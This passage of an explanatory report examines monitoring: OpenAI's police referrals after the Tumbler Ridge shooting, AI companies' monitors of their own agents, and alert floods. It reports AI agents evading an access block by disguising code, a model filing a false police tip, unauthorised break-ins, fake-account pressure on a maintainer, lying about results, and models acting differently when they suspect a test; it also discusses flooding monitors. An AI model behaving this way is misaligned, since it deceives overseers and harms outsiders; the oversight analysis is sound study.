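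According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems first search users' messages and behaviour for signs of danger. These systems include classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and the kind of hash matching that Amazon used. A trained reviewer then reads each flagged conversation in context and may dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. Investigators assess the most serious cases against a set of criteria, with help from mental-health and behavioural experts. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

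Police can also ask for records. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), they need valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In a referral, the company contacts the police first, and they may never have heard of the person.

### The account OpenAI banned but didn't report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account nearly eight months earlier.

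OpenAI's software had flagged the account in June 2025. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs months before*. Managers decided against it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral.

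After OpenAI banned the account, its owner kept using ChatGPT through a second one, which the company's system for catching banned users missed. OpenAI found the second account only after she was publicly named as the attacker, and then shared it with the police.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago" and would have reported the account under the new ones. The change therefore probably came before the shooting, although Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when journalists asked for the date. If it did, the company apparently didn't apply the new criteria to users it had already banned for violence. Reviewing those cases would have been a limited job and might have identified this one.

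British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the killings could have been prevented. A report in June 2025 would at least have given the police a chance to prevent them. But the police would have had to decide, more than seven months before the attack, what to do about someone who had written about violence but had no evident plan. The employees who favoured a report had the better judgement in this case. It is harder to say whether they would have been right to report every similar account, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many there were.

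### What a looser threshold costs

OpenAI made its criteria more flexible because a dangerous user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The company hasn't published the exact criteria, but an invented example shows the trade-off. Reviewers assess 100 people who are planning attacks and a million harmless users who write about violence. The planners mention each of the three details half the time, and the harmless users mention each one 5% of the time. In both groups, mentioning one detail makes the others no more likely.

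| Details required for a referral | Real plotters reported | Harmless users reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | about 13 | 125 | 9% |
| At least two | 50 | 7,250 | 0.7% |
| At least one | about 88 | about 143,000 | 0.06% |

Accepting two details instead of three catches four times as many plotters and reports 58 times as many harmless people. Finding 37 more plotters may justify 7,250 reports if the police only check whether each person owns a gun or has a record of violence, but it almost certainly doesn't if they send armed officers to every address.

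Human reviewers can do better than a rule that counts details, because they can notice that a user has kept bringing up the same real person for weeks, or that a violent scene is set in a medieval castle. But to catch people who reveal less, they still have to accept a higher share of false alarms.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, or slightly more than two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the announcement, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, gave no breakdown by country or outcome and no earlier figure for comparison. Readers therefore can't tell how much the looser criteria raised the number. Two hundred is very low for a service with hundreds of millions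 of users, and OpenAI is clearly not passing on everything its software flags.

OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It linked to two news stories as support, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom police accused of discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He allegedly wanted to kill the boy to avoid paying child support, Correio Braziliense (2026) reported in June. OpenAI had given the records to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry.

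The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and orders to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators lacked evidence that might have shown that he was using ChatGPT to write a story, or that he had carried on planning after it warned him.

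Police had more evidence in an American case. A man told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested After OpenAI*. He described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and shooting her if she rejected him. He had also called and texted her repeatedly and sent her photographs of guns he said he had bought. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him. The threats included a target, a means and a time, so even the strictest rule in the table would have flagged them. Police could check the calls and photographs without relying on the chats.

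A successful arrest doesn't show how many other referrals weren't credible. OpenAI could show this by publishing how many accounts it flagged, how many it referred to police and how many of those the police considered credible. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any of these figures.

The October announcement also introduced ways to intervene without calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after this happens several times, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. This may calm some people, but others may move to an unmonitored service, where reviewers would no longer see their conversations.

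### The people who read the chats

Reviewers need time to read a conversation before they can decide whether to report someone. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing material.

Because of the base-rate problem, even a very good automated detector is likely to produce such a backlog, mostly from false alarms. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot in a quarter and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them. Reviewers would have 500,000 harmless accounts to read. At ten minutes each, that would take about 83,000 hours, a quarter's work for roughly 170 full-time staff.

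A company with too few reviewers can raise the software's threshold so that it flags fewer conversations, but more flexible referral criteria don't help with conversations that no reviewer opens. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would also periodically reassess these automated thresholds. Hiring more reviewers would avoid the problem, but more strangers would then read private conversations.

### Fiction, role-play and provocation

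A threat can have the same wording as a line of dialogue. A novelist may ask how a character would get a rifle into a school, and a player in a role-playing game may describe a massacre in the first person. OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons, and that automated systems can miss what they intend.

The table is based on the assumption that harmless users rarely mention a target, a means and a time together, but a crime writer often needs all three to make a scene convincing. Writers may therefore be among the most common sources of false alarms under a strict rule. A user's claim that a conversation is fiction is weak evidence that it is, because a person planning an attack can type "this is for my novel" just as easily.

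Reviewers can sometimes tell a story from a plan by reading further. A story usually has invented names and scenes in which nobody gets hurt, while a plan may include the opening hours of a real building. But someone can rehearse a real attack as fiction for weeks before deciding to carry it out, and at first they may not know whether they are writing a story or making a plan.

Some people also write threats to provoke a reaction. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, by Al-Sibai, recounts the anger after OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users. A user who wants to test or mock the monitoring can type a threat in seconds. A malicious user could describe an attack from an account opened in someone else's name, or on a computer that person had left unlocked. This would be a form of swatting in which the company, rather than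 the hoaxer, contacts the police. Police might take the report more seriously than an anonymous call because trained staff had already reviewed the conversation. Before referring a case, a company could check whether the account's payment details, location and earlier conversations fit its apparent owner.

### Demands for earlier reports, and objections to them

Canadian ministers were "disappointed" after meeting OpenAI in February and threatened to change the law. Canadian privacy law did not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. Eby called for a national minimum standard, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. Taylor Owen, a member of the government's expert panel on online safety, also wanted binding rules. He told Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger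 safety protocols in the wake of the Tumbler Ridge*, that using the threat of regulation to make companies regulate themselves was "the wrong approach".

Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits over OpenAI's failure to alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts tied to violent ChatGPT*. The Logic, a Canadian publication, reported that a US judge ordered the release of ChatGPT records in early December 2026 in litigation over the shooting. The records could show how reviewers reached their decision, which O'Leary's letter covers in a few sentences.

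Critics of monitoring worry about what happens to everyone else's conversations. In October 2025, Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for research on law and the internet, discussed a warrant that required OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from two prompts. It argued that investigators will eventually ask for any data that a company stores in readable form, and will ask more often as the collection grows. That warrant came from a police investigation, not from OpenAI reporting its own user. But reviewers can only look back over weeks of conversations if the company keeps them, and the police can then ask for them too.

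Monitoring may also discourage people from discussing violent thoughts that they would never act on. Therapists face a similar conflict. In 1976, California's supreme court ruled that they must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Unlike a reviewer at OpenAI, who sees only the text, a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding.

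A legal duty to report would probably increase the number of false alarms. Companies already face lawsuits for missing an attacker, while a person whom police wrongly question may never learn who reported them. If the law fined companies for failing to report but not for reporting carelessly, they would have the same reason to over-report that they have with the CyberTipline. A better law would also specify what a report must contain, including both sides of the conversation, and require companies to publish how many of their reports the police found useful.

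### A false tip from Claude

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It could reach the websites because Anthropic had given it live internet access.

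The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, both from October 2026.

If the tip had been more convincing, detectives might have spent the two-month delay looking for a witness who didn't exist or questioning an innocent person. They could have checked the tip against the case file, but a new detail about an old murder is valuable because it isn't in the file. Anthropic could find out much more easily than the detectives that a model had written the tip, but only if someone examined the records of what its models had done.

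Penalties that might deter a hoaxer have no obvious effect on a model that isn't trying to gain anything from the police, so the developer has to prevent such reports. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Police therefore also have a stake in how well AI companies monitor their own agents, since they receive the resulting reports.

Police websites could require proof that a person is sending the tip, but witnesses to a murder often want to stay anonymous. Filtering out text that looks machine-written could send true accounts to the spam folder, because a witness who speaks little English may use a chatbot to translate what they saw.

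## AI companies' monitoring of their own AI agents

Anthropic took two months to detect and report Claude's false murder tip, although the evidence was in its own records. AI agents run commands and open files over many steps with little supervision, and they produce far more records than people can read. AI companies therefore have other AI models read the records first. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), these monitors were the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies by November 2026. Serious misbehaviour is rare, so the companies also stage it to test their monitors, and the staged cases reach the same reviewers as the real ones.

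### How one model reviews another

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor may read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. OpenAI's monitor, which the company described in March 2026 in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, reads both. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what the user or the company wants.

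*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews coding sessions after they end. It reads the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the agent's replies, every command the agent ran and its result, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the agent writes down as it works. The monitor looks for actions that don't fit the user's request or that break the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns the case a category and a severity level and alerts staff to anything suspicious. Two teams, one for safety and one for security incidents, review the moderate cases. Staff see only the flagged sessions, so most employees' work stays private.

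In one session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled code in small steps so that no single step looked alarming, then switched to a permitted method. Software that scored each command separately might have passed them all. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the workaround. Rewriting them made similar cases rarer but didn't end them.

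In another case, which was harder to interpret, what appeared to be an automated program sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent began replying with orders to delete security keys, as if it were trying to inject instructions into its user. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused and not seriously attempting an injection.

A monitor that reads finished sessions can't prevent the first deletion or leak. OpenAI hopes that faster reviews will eventually let it check actions before the agent takes them. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a detection can trigger either an automatic safeguard or a human review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both monitoring after the fact and filters that block an agent's actions. Blocking is safer when the monitor is right, but a wrongly blocked action interrupts someone's work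 as well as taking up a reviewer's time.

### About seven alerts a day

Over five months, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. "Tens of millions" means between 10 million and 100 million, so the alert rate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 sessions. The false-positive rate at that severity could not have exceeded the alert rate, even if every alert was false. At best, it met the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson's small site would have needed.

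A thousand alerts in about 150 days is roughly seven a day. The table uses guessed review times to show what would happen if agents ran ten times as many sessions at the same alert rate.

| | Five months to March 2026 | Ten times the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 67,000 to 670,000 | 670,000 to 6.7 million |
| Moderate alerts a day | about 7 | about 67 |
| Daily work at 30 minutes an alert | 3 hours | 33 hours |
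| Daily work at two hours an alert | 13 hours | 133 hours |

One person on call can usually finish a 30-minute review before the next alert arrives if there are seven alerts a day. At 67 a day, nearly three arrive every hour and one person can review only two, so the company would need two reviewers on duty day and night, which takes about nine full-time employees. It could leave the night's alerts until morning, but then it would gain little from a monitor that finishes within 30 minutes.

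### Staged cases in the queue

Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke or stage misbehaviour to find weaknesses. The log accurately records what the agent did, but these alerts are synthetic signals because the apparent emergency is an exercise.

Tarre doesn't give the share of alerts that came from tests. If it was 70%, real work produced 300 alerts, or one per 33,000 to 333,000 sessions. The workload would grow more slowly than in the table, because the number of test alerts depends on how many tests the company runs. With ten times as much real work and the same number of tests, there would be 3,000 alerts from real work and 700 from tests over five months, or about 25 a day.

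OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for rare cases such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim. By March, only constructed examples had reached that level. A reviewer who knows this may assume that the next alert at that level is also a test. Staff could check the alert against a register of planned tests, provided every team enters its tests there.

The lack of real alerts at the highest level says little about how often agents scheme unless the monitor would detect it. If *n* independent sessions produce no alerts and the monitor detects a share *d* of real cases, the true rate is probably below

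3 / (*n* × *d*)

with 95% confidence. For 10 million sessions and a perfect monitor, the limit is about 1 in 3.3 million. If the monitor detects only 1% of cases, the limit is 1 in 33,000, and the 10 million sessions could contain 300 cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary use.

### Tuning a monitor on invented cases

A company needs cases whose correct answer it already knows to measure what a monitor misses. It needs about 100 of them to estimate the detection rate to within ten percentage points. If serious misbehaviour occurs in one session in 10 million, collecting 100 real cases would mean searching a billion sessions with a monitor that already worked. Staged cases are available immediately, and the company can also use them to choose a threshold by comparing how many staged cases and how many ordinary sessions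 each threshold would flag.

A monitor tuned on staged tests may detect the staging instead of the misbehaviour. Suppose the testers always tempt the agent with a file called "secrets". The company adjusts the monitor until it catches every case, but the monitor may now be reacting to the file's name. It would then do well on the next test but miss an agent that copied a customer list. Testers can check for this by putting the same file in harmless sessions. If the monitor flags those too, it is probably reacting to the name.

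Staged cases may also be too easy. OpenAI's monitor made no mistakes in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company noted that the task was easier in several ways than monitoring real work.

OpenAI had one check that didn't depend on staging. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice, which a monitor will probably flag too. The result is also weaker evidence if there were few reports. With only 20, a monitor that detects 86% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of flagging all of them.

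The monitor covered more than 99.9% of sessions. The rest were mainly in custom or local setups. If those sessions produced moderate alerts at the average rate, the monitor would miss about one such alert in five months. The number could be much higher if people use unusual setups for riskier work.

Because the monitor is an AI model, it may share the agent's blind spots or even cooperate with it. OpenAI therefore has several monitors, including older models, read each session. As with news sources, extra monitors add little if they all make the same mistakes.

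Outsiders could test some of a company's assurances. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. The evaluators would check whether the monitors cover all internal use, would detect an agent that had escaped the company's control, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

### Real break-ins that looked like exercises

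Anthropic published figures from a much larger search in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, so a reviewer who dismissed the logs as test material would have missed real break-ins.

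Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access and found three of the incidents. The search had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

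The first scan removed 98% of the transcripts, but the remaining 9.2 million were too many for people to read. At ten minutes each, they would take one person more than 750 working years. If Claude wrongly flagged even one in 1,000, staff would have about 9,200 false alerts to check.

The second search is good evidence that incidents like the four known ones are rare. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because an agent can do harm without going online. The results also cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's alert rate, because Anthropic was looking for one type of incident in material that came largely from tests and training.

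Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added staged test cases modelled on the incidents. One is a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, misconfigured so that it cannot be solved within the rules. The new cases may well catch a repeat of the incidents, but a different configuration error could produce behaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

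### Models that suspect a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. UK AISI published its results in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 gives the figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

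Anthropic tries to measure whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during behaviour tests, and a judge model scored whether awareness of being in a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this effect in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

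Anthropic thinks the suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The company still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model, Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be much better behaved, or better at recognising such scenarios.

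Anthropic and UK AISI have already disagreed about what caused a similar improvement. In July, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Newer models behaved better when researchers recreated the situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the disagreement over whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of the test.

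Changing only what the model knows about the test is one way to separate the two explanations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%, so a tester who announced the test would have seen about a fifth as much cheating as one who didn't. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

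peralice also nearly dismissed some correct alerts. A grader had marked several of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's descriptions sounded so honest that the grader appeared to be at fault. In fact, the model had lied about the numbers in its own code. Human reviewers of agent sessions could make the same mistake if they read the agent's explanation and don't check what it did.

When a model suspects it is being tested, a pass can be almost worthless as evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a company wants to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one. The reliable model behaves well 98% of the time. The unreliable one does too when it suspects a test, but otherwise behaves well only 60% of the time. If the unreliable model never suspects a test, ten passes in a row favour the reliable model by about 135 to 1. If it suspects 96% of the tests, it passes 96.5% of all tests,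 and ten passes favour the reliable model by only 1.17 to 1. The company would then need more than 300 passes in a row to get equally strong evidence, and even the reliable model would almost never manage that.

Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Monitors should do the same when grading severity, because an agent that says it is in a simulation may be wrong.

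Monitoring models during real work can reveal behaviour that tests missed. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour review before using it more widely inside the company. Its most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Such monitoring isn't a complete solution, because a very suspicious model may mistake real work for a test too. If the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, it could start behaving badly when it gets better at recognising real work.

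### Filters that block harmless requests

AI companies also monitor their customers' requests, using safety filters that can block a request immediately. Customers suffer most from the filters' mistakes. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests because it wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. Anthropic made a similar choice for Opus 5.5, but called it temporary while it worked to reduce false positives, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

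Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and Anthropic says the new model's protection is just as strong. If both statements are right, more than half of the requests that the older filters blocked in those tests were safe to answer.

An attacker can also cause such mistakes deliberately. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that adding a short piece of text to harmless requests could make a safety filter reject them. The attacker needs a way to insert the text, such as a template that many people use, and those users then lose access to the model.

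There appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately flooding an AI company's agent monitor outside research. Attackers have worn down people who approve logins, as in the Uber case, but an internal agent monitor is harder for outsiders to reach than a login system or a police telephone line. To reach it, they would have to plant something many of the agents read, such as a web page or bug report. Companies might also keep such an attack quiet or mistake it for a fault in the monitor.

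If an attacker's page had triggered the monitor in 1% of OpenAI's daily sessions, the company's staff would have received between 670 and 6,700 extra alerts a day. A popular security tutorial full of sample attacks could have the same effect by accident. Software that grouped the alerts by the page the agents had read could reduce them to one case for a person to examine.

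## How a flood changes a monitor over time

A company that raises its threshold or adds a filter after a flood changes which alerts its reviewers see the next day. Senders may then change what they send. These effects can outlast the flood. Five feedback loops matter most, and the evidence for them varies.

| Loop | First step | What follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Operators flag fewer events | They miss more real threats, and senders adapt | Misses observed in tornado warnings, adaptation in spam |
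| Labels | Hurried verdicts train the next detector | Reviewers see fewer of the threats they misjudged | Mostly modelled; deliberate attempts observed |
| Sources | Other people repeat a monitor's claims | The claims return as apparent confirmation | Repetition observed; model collapse only in theory and experiments |
| Automated triage | Software closes junk | Senders test new versions and send more | Testing observed; effect on volume mostly modelled |
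| Disbelief | People receive many false warnings | They ignore some true ones | Observed, but studies disagree about its size |

### Stricter thresholds

Raising the threshold is the quickest way to shorten a queue of 40,000 alerts. In the first section's example, suppose a stricter threshold cuts the detection rate from 99% to 70%. Ordinary false alerts fall to 1,000 a day and synthetic ones to 5,000. Reviewers who pick 2,000 alerts at random now find about 23 real threats, up from 5.

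The senders then notice that fewer of their signals have an effect and copy the features of those that still do. The improvement disappears once 30,000 synthetic alerts a day get through again.

| | Old threshold, during the flood | Stricter threshold | After senders adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 99 | 70 | 70 |
| Ordinary false alerts | 9,999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Synthetic alerts | 30,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
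| Real threats found in 2,000 reviews | about 5 | about 23 | between 4 and 5 |
| Real threats never flagged | 1% | 30% | 30% |

Hiring has also become less useful, because a team large enough to read every alert would find only 70 threats under the new threshold, down from 99 under the old one. An attacker who learns the threshold can stay below it. Even without adapting, the senders could restore the 30,000 alerts by sending six times as many events, which would cost $3,000 a day at one cent per event.

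If the flood stopped, though, the reviewers could read all 1,070 remaining alerts and find 70 threats, up from the 20 they found originally. A stricter threshold suits a small team as long as nobody adapts to it.

US tornado forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings in 2012, after a disastrous spring in 2011 led to calls for fewer false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examines 31 years of warnings. Forecasters gave advance warning of 70% of tornadoes in 2011, but about 50% from 2013 to 2016. When they did warn in advance, the average notice fell from 18.8 minutes before 2012 to 15.6 minutes from 2012 on.

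Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory, which separates skill (how well the evidence distinguishes tornadoes from other storms) from the threshold (how much evidence a forecaster requires before warning). The results after 2012 fit the same level of skill as before, but a higher threshold. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not faced the same pressure, barely changed in 2012, so a general decline in forecasting probably doesn't explain the change in tornado warnings.

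Between 2011 and 2015, the share of tornado warnings that were false fell only from 73% to 70%, while the official detection rate fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This trade-off may be less bad than it looks. The higher threshold for issuing warnings wasn't the only cause of the drop in detection, because forecasters also began issuing more 30-minute warnings and fewer 45-minute ones. Detection also fell most for weak tornadoes, which rarely kill anyone.

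The Weather Service could measure what it had lost because a missed tornado usually leaves damage. A company may never learn of a missed intrusion unless it looks for one. In the example, 30 missed threats are among about a million unflagged events, so reviewers would have to read roughly 35,000 random events to find one. It would be better to sample events that the old threshold would have flagged and the new one doesn't. Before the senders adapt, that group contains 29 threats among about 34,000 events, so 200 reviews a day would find one about every six days.

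Those reviews would take a tenth of the team's capacity, but they would show what the stricter threshold misses. curl's maintainers get this information without extra work, because they still read the reports that don't meet their stricter standard for a vulnerability. Brooks and Correia recommend setting goals for false alarms and missed detections together, since forecasters can easily improve either figure by letting the other get worse.

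### Hurried verdicts as training data

An analyst with too many alerts may close a real one as harmless. If the company trains its next detector on past verdicts, the detector learns to score similar alerts lower, and fewer of them reach a reviewer who might notice the mistake. In the workflow that Ndichu and colleagues describe, analysts' feedback can influence both the detectors that generate alerts and the filters that shorten the queue, so one hurried verdict may make both less accurate.

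Researchers have studied a similar loop in policing, where software directs officers to neighbourhoods and then learns from the crimes they find there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer goes to the neighbourhood that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

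If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% to the other, the software eventually sends all patrols to the second. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on the starting numbers and luck, and the software never detects that the neighbourhoods are alike.

A complete takeover can take a very long time, however. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, it will usually take more than a billion daily visits before the second neighbourhood receives 90% of them. When the rates are this close, a lasting random imbalance is more likely in practice than a complete takeover.

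Larger differences have faster effects. Ensign and colleagues simulated two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and letting old incidents gradually drop out of the data. The busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% within 1,000 days. Residents can report a crime whether or not the police patrol their street, so their reports reduced the error, but did not remove it.

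A security team could create the same problem when it divides its time between types of alert. Suppose 1% of type A alerts and 1.5% of type B alerts are real threats. Each month, the team divides 2,000 reviews between the two types in proportion to the number of threats it confirmed in each the month before.

| Month | Type A alerts reviewed | Type B alerts reviewed | Threats found in A | Threats found in B |
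|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 800 | 1,200 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 615 | 1,385 | 6 | 21 |
| 5 | 330 | 1,670 | 3 | 25 |
| 10 | 51 | 1,949 | 0 or 1 | 29 |

The total number of threats found rises from 25 to about 30, so the team appears to be improving. But by the tenth month it reads only 51 type A alerts, and there is a 60% chance that none of them is real. If the team finds no real threats among them, its formula assigns no reviews to type A the next month. Without reviews, the team can't find type A threats, so the formula keeps assigning none, even if attackers switch to type A.

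The team can prevent this by dividing the number of threats it finds by the number of alerts it reviewed. It would then compare 1% with 1.5% every month and keep the split at 40 to 60. Ensign and colleagues propose a similar remedy that discards some of the data. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two neighbourhoods, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. When the researchers filtered the data this way for PredPol, a commercial policing program, its simulated patrols moved close to the correct split.

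Neither correction helps if the verdicts are wrong. A team that hurries through type A and misses half its threats will calculate a rate of 0.5% instead of 1%, even if it counts its reviews carefully.

### When retraining settles down

The policing software is an example of performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the data it receives later. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy it was meant to predict (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning and worked out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

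Suppose a company retrains its junk filter each month to require as much supporting evidence as the average junk report contained the month before. Senders respond with ten lines of evidence plus half the number the filter currently requires. If the requirement starts at zero, it rises to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 lines over four months and approaches 20. If senders instead supply ten lines plus 1.2 times the requirement, it rises to 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7 and keeps growing. Honest reporters would have to meet the same rising requirement.

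Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single model, for suitably well-behaved measures of error, if

ε < *γ* / *β*

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, *γ* is how sharply the model's error curve bends around its lowest point, and *β* is how much a change in the data can alter the curve's slope. If the filter minimises squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the example, ε is 0.5 in the first version and 1.2 in the second.

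A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data it receives don't contradict it. They also distinguish learning, which fits the model better to existing data, from steering, which changes the data to make the model's task easier. A hotline could reduce its errors by steering if it made difficult cases harder to report.

Even an accurate model can be harmful. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always possible, even when they influence the events they predict, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, if a detector predicts that reviewers will confirm no type A alerts and therefore hides those alerts, its prediction will be correct every month because reviewers never see them.

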